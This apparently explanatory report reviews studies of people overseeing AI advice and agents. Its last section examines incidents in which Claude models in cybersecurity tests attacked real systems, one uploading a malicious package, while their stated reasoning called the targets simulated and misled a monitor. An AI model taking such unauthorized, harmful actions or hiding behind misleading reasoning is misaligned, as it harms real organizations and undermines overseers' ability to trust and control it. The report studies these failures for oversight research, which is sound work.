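Experiments with people often test something simpler than overseeing an agent. An AI system gives an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person decides whether to accept it.

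Good explanations should help people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured this objectively. The interventions improved reliance in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies recruited novices, so the review provides little evidence about professionals. Raees and Papangelis also caution against measuring trust instead, because someone can trust a system highly and still fail to notice which of its answers are wrong.

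Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for ways to help people correct a language model's mistakes. Their tasks included factual questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. They selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. One group of participants answered without help, and another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

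Seeing two of the model's candidate answers with explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with its help beat it by the equivalent of less than one question. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, their accuracy did not fall, but the 5.3-point rise was not statistically significant. Because participants saw the answers and explanations together, the experiment does not show what the explanations contributed.

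In another version, the model divided each question into smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, but it did not help with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Similarly, if the agent divides its work on the refund into finding the order, checking the price and making the payment, the manager could confirm every step without asking why there was a refund.

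The model's confidence was also a poor guide to when it needed human help, because its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. So an agent's statement that it is 90% sure would be a weak reason to approve a refund. Rerunning the agent better measures how consistently it acts, though it can be consistently wrong.

People seem to want evidence they can inspect themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims and an AI system's verdicts on them. The experiment varied the type of explanation, how certain the system was and whether it was correct. Participants could always open the underlying evidence, and they relied on it in every condition. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

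This is reassuring only if people can recognize a flawed explanation. The goodwill story about the refund has no visible flaw, so a manager who reads it might never open the memory note.

### When people supervise agents

Supervising an agent is harder than judging a single piece of advice because the overseer first has to find the step that needs judging. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. As people do less of the work themselves, they may lose the skills they need to notice a mistake. Their position paper draws partly on research about older automation, but two experiments from 2026 support parts of its argument.

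*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

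Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defective programs they handed in. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than the others, but participants who rated their Python skill as advanced fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for self-rated beginners.

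A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and only six people contributed to the second figure. If the pattern holds, a manager who has just read 50 explanations of sensible refunds is poorly prepared to examine the next one.

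Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who missed a defect had often performed generic checks or failed to produce evidence that could reveal it. Others had such evidence but misinterpreted it, so lack of effort was not the only problem. Useful evidence would look different if the agent were wrong. For the refund, a rerun without the note meets this standard, but a log entry showing that the payment succeeded does not.

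Better explanations can speed up a review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the price for young people and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, which was in the agent's log along with everything else.

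For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked the ones the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged finished tasks. They recognized 39% of the agent's wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' comments are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable and resembled what they would have done.

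A manager could easily make this mistake with the refund, because reading the customer's message, looking up the order and paying the money back are all reasonable steps.

The third study compared Magentic-UI's normal display with an improved specification that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the log. Participants used each display to judge four answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Normal display | New display |
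|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the difference in time could be chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The researchers filled in the requirements from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The display made the agent's claims easier to read but did not verify them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

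Participants valued the list of assumptions because it reminded them of options the agent had not tried. They also wanted the display to distinguish information that contradicted a requirement from information the agent had never found. In the refund case, "the agent did not open the refund policy" would be an entry of the second kind. No attribution method would produce this entry, because a document the agent never read is not among its input features.

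### Claude's stated reasons in four real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. When the company first reported three of the incidents in July, it stated that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of a simulation. It based this on the models' reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs on that basis alone.

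Two of the models had called the internet a simulation, and the more serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. To find out whether it had been able to recognize the signs that its surroundings were real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% of them that way in its reasoning. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and left the question open for the other 27%. Some of this gap may come from asking the copies directly, since the original model had a different task to think about. But because the copies could identify most of the cues in isolation, the model appears to have discounted them during the incident.

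The investigators then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, and reran it from there many times. With stronger evidence that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it continued with harmful actions in about 45% of runs either way. An overseer who read these traces would see that the model had noticed the evidence and might reasonably assume that it had taken the evidence into account, but the reruns show no clear effect on what the model did.

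A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An explanation that only listed the reminder as something the model had read would not show this difference.

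In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model's stated reasoning was more informative. The model wrote that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because the network could reach it and its name was almost the same as the fictional target's. The investigators added different cues to test what this depended on.

| Cue added to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
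|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, which fits the model having already accepted this in its reasoning. Evidence about permission made a large difference, but the model questioned whether it was authorized in only 1.5% of reruns. A list of the reasons it gave would therefore usually have left out permission, the consideration that could have stopped it.

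In follow-up questioning, investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the system, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. Asking for the source of a permission was more useful than asking whether there was one. The second question may have been leading, though, so the concession does not prove that the model had known this all along.

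Mythos 5's answers were less stable. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

A third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name. The name seems to be why it stopped, because the model never stopped in reruns with a fictional name. But with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. An overseer would need to know that frequency as well as the reason, because the reason alone would probably lead them to expect the model to stop again.

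The investigators also used natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 steps at which Mythos 5 explicitly called it simulated. They treat this as weak evidence, because the tool can produce false descriptions. They say they trust the models' reasoning and answers to questions most, since researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, because the reasoning had led to the mistaken claim in July. The reruns provided the clearest evidence about which cues mattered, although their edited transcripts and simulated tool results may not reproduce the original situation. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

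The stated reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. When the investigators gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of their monitors, it flagged only about 1% of the actions as suspicious, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When they removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The unreleased model's reasoning instead helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm there. An overseer, human or software, therefore has reason to judge the actions before reading why the agent thought they were acceptable.
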